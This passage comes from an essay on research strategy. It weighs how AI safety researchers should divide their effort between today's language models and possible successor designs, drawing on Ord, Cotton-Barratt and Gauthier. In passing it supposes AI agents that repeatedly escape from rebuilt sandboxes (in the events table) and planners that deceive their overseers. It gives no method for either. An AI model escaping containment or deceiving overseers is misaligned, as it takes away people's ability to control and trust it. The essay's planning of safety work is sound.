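The comparison also assumes that the successor either arrives or doesn't, but a language model might gradually acquire continual learning, a planner and a world model without anything replacing it. Research on those features would then still be partly useful, which is a reason to study features that several designs share. Wang and colleagues observe that architectural labels change quickly, while the interfaces that matter for safety are comparatively stable. In a planner, these interfaces include the point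 where a predicted future receives a score and the internal summary of the situation on which all the predictions depend.

Several designs could share a fault in how their world models summarize a situation. MuZero, a game-playing program, learns a world model that predicts only what it needs for choosing good moves. Such a model may represent two situations identically if they will earn the same reward, even if a person is standing in the way in one of them. Research on how to make a model keep that distinction could apply to both Sutton's learners and LeCun's planners, so it has a higher *c* than research on the details of either.

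Lowering *t* for the harm of speeding up a successor may bias the comparison against specific research, because agnostic work can speed up AI too. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Better tests and sandboxes, for example, make it easier to release a powerful agent. If they shorten timelines as much as research on a successor does, *a* should fall as well, and the threshold moves back towards 21%.

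It is also unclear which successors *p* should include. Some researchers are almost certain that the paradigm will change before superintelligence, and disagree only about whether this will happen before AIs do most of the research. If it happens afterwards, those AIs could study the new design themselves, and human work from 2026 would matter less. The counterargument is that people will still need to understand the problem well enough to recognise when an AI's plausible answer is wrong.

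### Working now or working later

An hour of work in 2026 may be worth more or less than an hour in 2031. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calls the main drawback of starting early *nearsightedness*. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so early researchers may study the wrong risk or the wrong way of addressing it. They may also do work that later tools would make easy or that others would have done anyway. Ord thinks that specific research done early could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

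Applying a factor of ten directly to the example would lower *t* from 4 to 0.4, and agnostic work would be the better choice even if the successor were certain to arrive. But that would count the risk of studying the wrong successor twice, since *p* already includes it. If Ord's other reasons together halve the value of early work, *t* is 2 and the threshold is 47%. Nearsightedness is still a strong argument for waiting.

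Ord counters that some work has *serial depth*, meaning that people have to finish its stages in order, so adding workers doesn't speed it up much. Suppose designing a safe reward function takes ten rounds of proposing, testing and revising, and each round takes six months. Two years of warning leaves time for only four rounds, however many people join. By contrast, 200 separate experiments are easy to divide among more people, so a team can leave those until the successor appears.

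Ord is less certain about serial depth than about his other considerations. He notes that examples from business suggest it calls for a head start of a couple of years at most. Byrnes expects at most two years of warning, so a project that needs two years would have no margin. Nobody knows whether designing reward functions is more like a business project or a much slower science.

He also accepts some early research for its indirect benefits. It can show whether a risk is real, and it can give a subject enough academic standing to attract many more people. These benefits could justify Byrnes's call for a field of reward function design even if every current proposal is wrong.

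Cotton-Barratt wrote partly in reply to Ord. He argues that many people will have time to prepare for a danger that comes late, but only those working today can prepare for one that comes soon. He compared the value of an extra unit of work on two cases, AI that arrives within 20 years and AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. His formula multiplies three ratios: how likely the early case is relative to the late one, how much more clearly researchers can see what would help in the early case, and how much more work the late case will eventually attract. The median guesses of a few colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable, although they thought it much less likely. Guesses for the last ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and Cotton-Barratt warns that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the result.

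The same reasoning applies to successors. If brain-like AGI arrives in 2046, researchers will have had two decades to study it, probably with a much better idea of its design. If it arrives in 2031, the few people studying it now will have done a large part of the work. Specific research in 2026 should therefore concentrate on designs that could arrive soon and with little warning, even if a later date is more likely.

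If the successor is further off, there is more reason to train people first. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* notes that money, researchers and knowledge can all compound, and puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year. At 20%, a field grows about sixfold in ten years. So a researcher who spends 2026 teaching may contribute more to a problem in 2036 than one who starts on it immediately.

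Ord has moved a little towards early work. In *Broad Timelines* (2026) he writes that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which multiplies the value of direct work today. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He gives a one-in-five chance that it comes within five years, so a project that needs five years, such as starting a research field, keeps about 80% of its expected value. He also advises being less enthusiastic about approaches tailored to today's world, and points out that transformers did not exist nine years earlier.

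### Confidence in the current paradigm

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Gauthier argued that people who bet on present-day safety work should consider how confident they are that the current paradigm will last. He gives the example of horses in New York. The city had over a hundred thousand of them in the 1890s, and their manure threatened public health. Engineers worked on removing it, and then the car made the problem irrelevant. Collisions remained a problem, but safety measures for cars, such as stop lights and airbags, have little in common with ways of controlling a runaway horse.

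Safety research can fail in both of these ways. Monitoring written reasoning would have no purpose if the successor didn't produce any. Deception would still be a problem in a planner, but researchers might need an entirely new way to detect it.

Gauthier's argument mainly concerns research on the current paradigm, so it bears on how much total effort the field should put into hedges. Someone who is 90% sure that language models will remain dominant has 10% left for all successors combined, or about 3% for each of three equally likely candidates. With the starting figures, 3% is far too low to justify a large programme on any of them. At 40% confidence, each candidate has a 20% chance, which is close to the threshold, and research that applies only to language models looks much riskier.

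He also thinks that engineers in the age of the horse could not have foreseen the dangers of cars. If so, his analogy counts against research on a particular successor as much as against research on language models. But Karl Benz patented a motor car in 1886, and anyone who examined one in the 1890s could have predicted collisions. Smog from millions of exhaust pipes would have been much harder to predict. Studying small world models today could likewise reveal some dangers early, but it could miss any that appear only at scale.

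One safety researcher largely accepted Gauthier's argument but kept working on existing methods. He thought his work might well be useless after a paradigm change, but he knew of no alternative much more likely to remain useful, and the work would matter a great deal if powerful AI came soon. This reply is sensible where every hedge is weak. It is less convincing when the alternative is containment, which protects against language models now and would need fairly little adaptation later.

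Gauthier suggests a way to check how much a method depends on the paradigm. He lists assumptions that he expects to become obsolete within decades, including that training is separate from release, that learning is gradient-based, and that a system optimises a defined task. A safety method should work whether or not each assumption holds. A one-off test before release fails this check once an agent learns on the job, while a firewall passes for all three assumptions. Going through the list takes an afternoon and would give a team a better estimate of *a* than a guess.

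### Events that should change the division

The next table starts from the 44% share and changes one input at a time. The sizes of the changes are invented, but their direction follows from the formula.

| Event | Change | Share for research on that successor |
|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory moves its largest training run to the design | *p* rises from 15% to 40% | 63% |
| The design's main backers give it up | *p* falls to 3% | 24% |
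| In a trial run, a team adapts its tests and sandbox to a new kind of agent within weeks | *a* rises from 1 to 1.5 | 34% |
| Agents keep escaping from rebuilt sandboxes | *a* falls to 0.6 | 56% |
| Findings about the successor also hold for language models | *c* rises from 0.05 to 0.2 | 56% |
| Developers use the safety research to build the successor faster | *t* falls from 4 to 3 | 37% |

A change in a laboratory's largest training run would be the clearest signal, but it would come late. If Alexander is right that the big laboratories could switch within months, a team that waits for this signal will have to hire and train people in the time that remains. It would be better to agree beforehand to move a few people after a weak signal and more after a strong one. For example, if an AMI planner learned an unfamiliar physical task that language models of its size could not, a field of 100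 people might move five to research on planners. It could move 20 more if a second laboratory repeated the result at larger scale. A false alarm after the first result would then waste five people's time for a year, which is tolerable.

Researchers should do less work on a particular successor now if they see signs that it will arrive gradually, even if those signs also make the successor more likely. If progress is as gradual as Greenblatt expects, they will learn more about its design each year and can still prepare in time. A small system that learns unusually well on cheap hardware would be a reason to do more of this work now, because it would suggest a shorter warning and because containment would protect against fewer of the people able to build such a system.

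Evidence that language models can invent new paradigms would be harder to interpret. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Ord, writes that whether AI can drive its own improvement depends largely on whether progress needs mostly step-by-step optimisation or rare creative ideas, which current models have not yet shown they can produce. If they did produce one, some successor would become more likely. But an AI might well choose a design that nobody has listed, so *p* could fall for each known candidate. The right response would be to shift effort from any one design to agnostic methods and shared interfaces.

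A safety team can't control most of these events, but it could carry out the trial run in the table now. LeCun's planner, LeWorldModel, is small enough to practise on. A team that has only tested language models could give it a guardrail, build tests and a monitor for it, and record how many weeks each job takes. If all the jobs together take three weeks, most research specific to planners can wait, but if they take nine months, the team may have to start before a successor looks promising.
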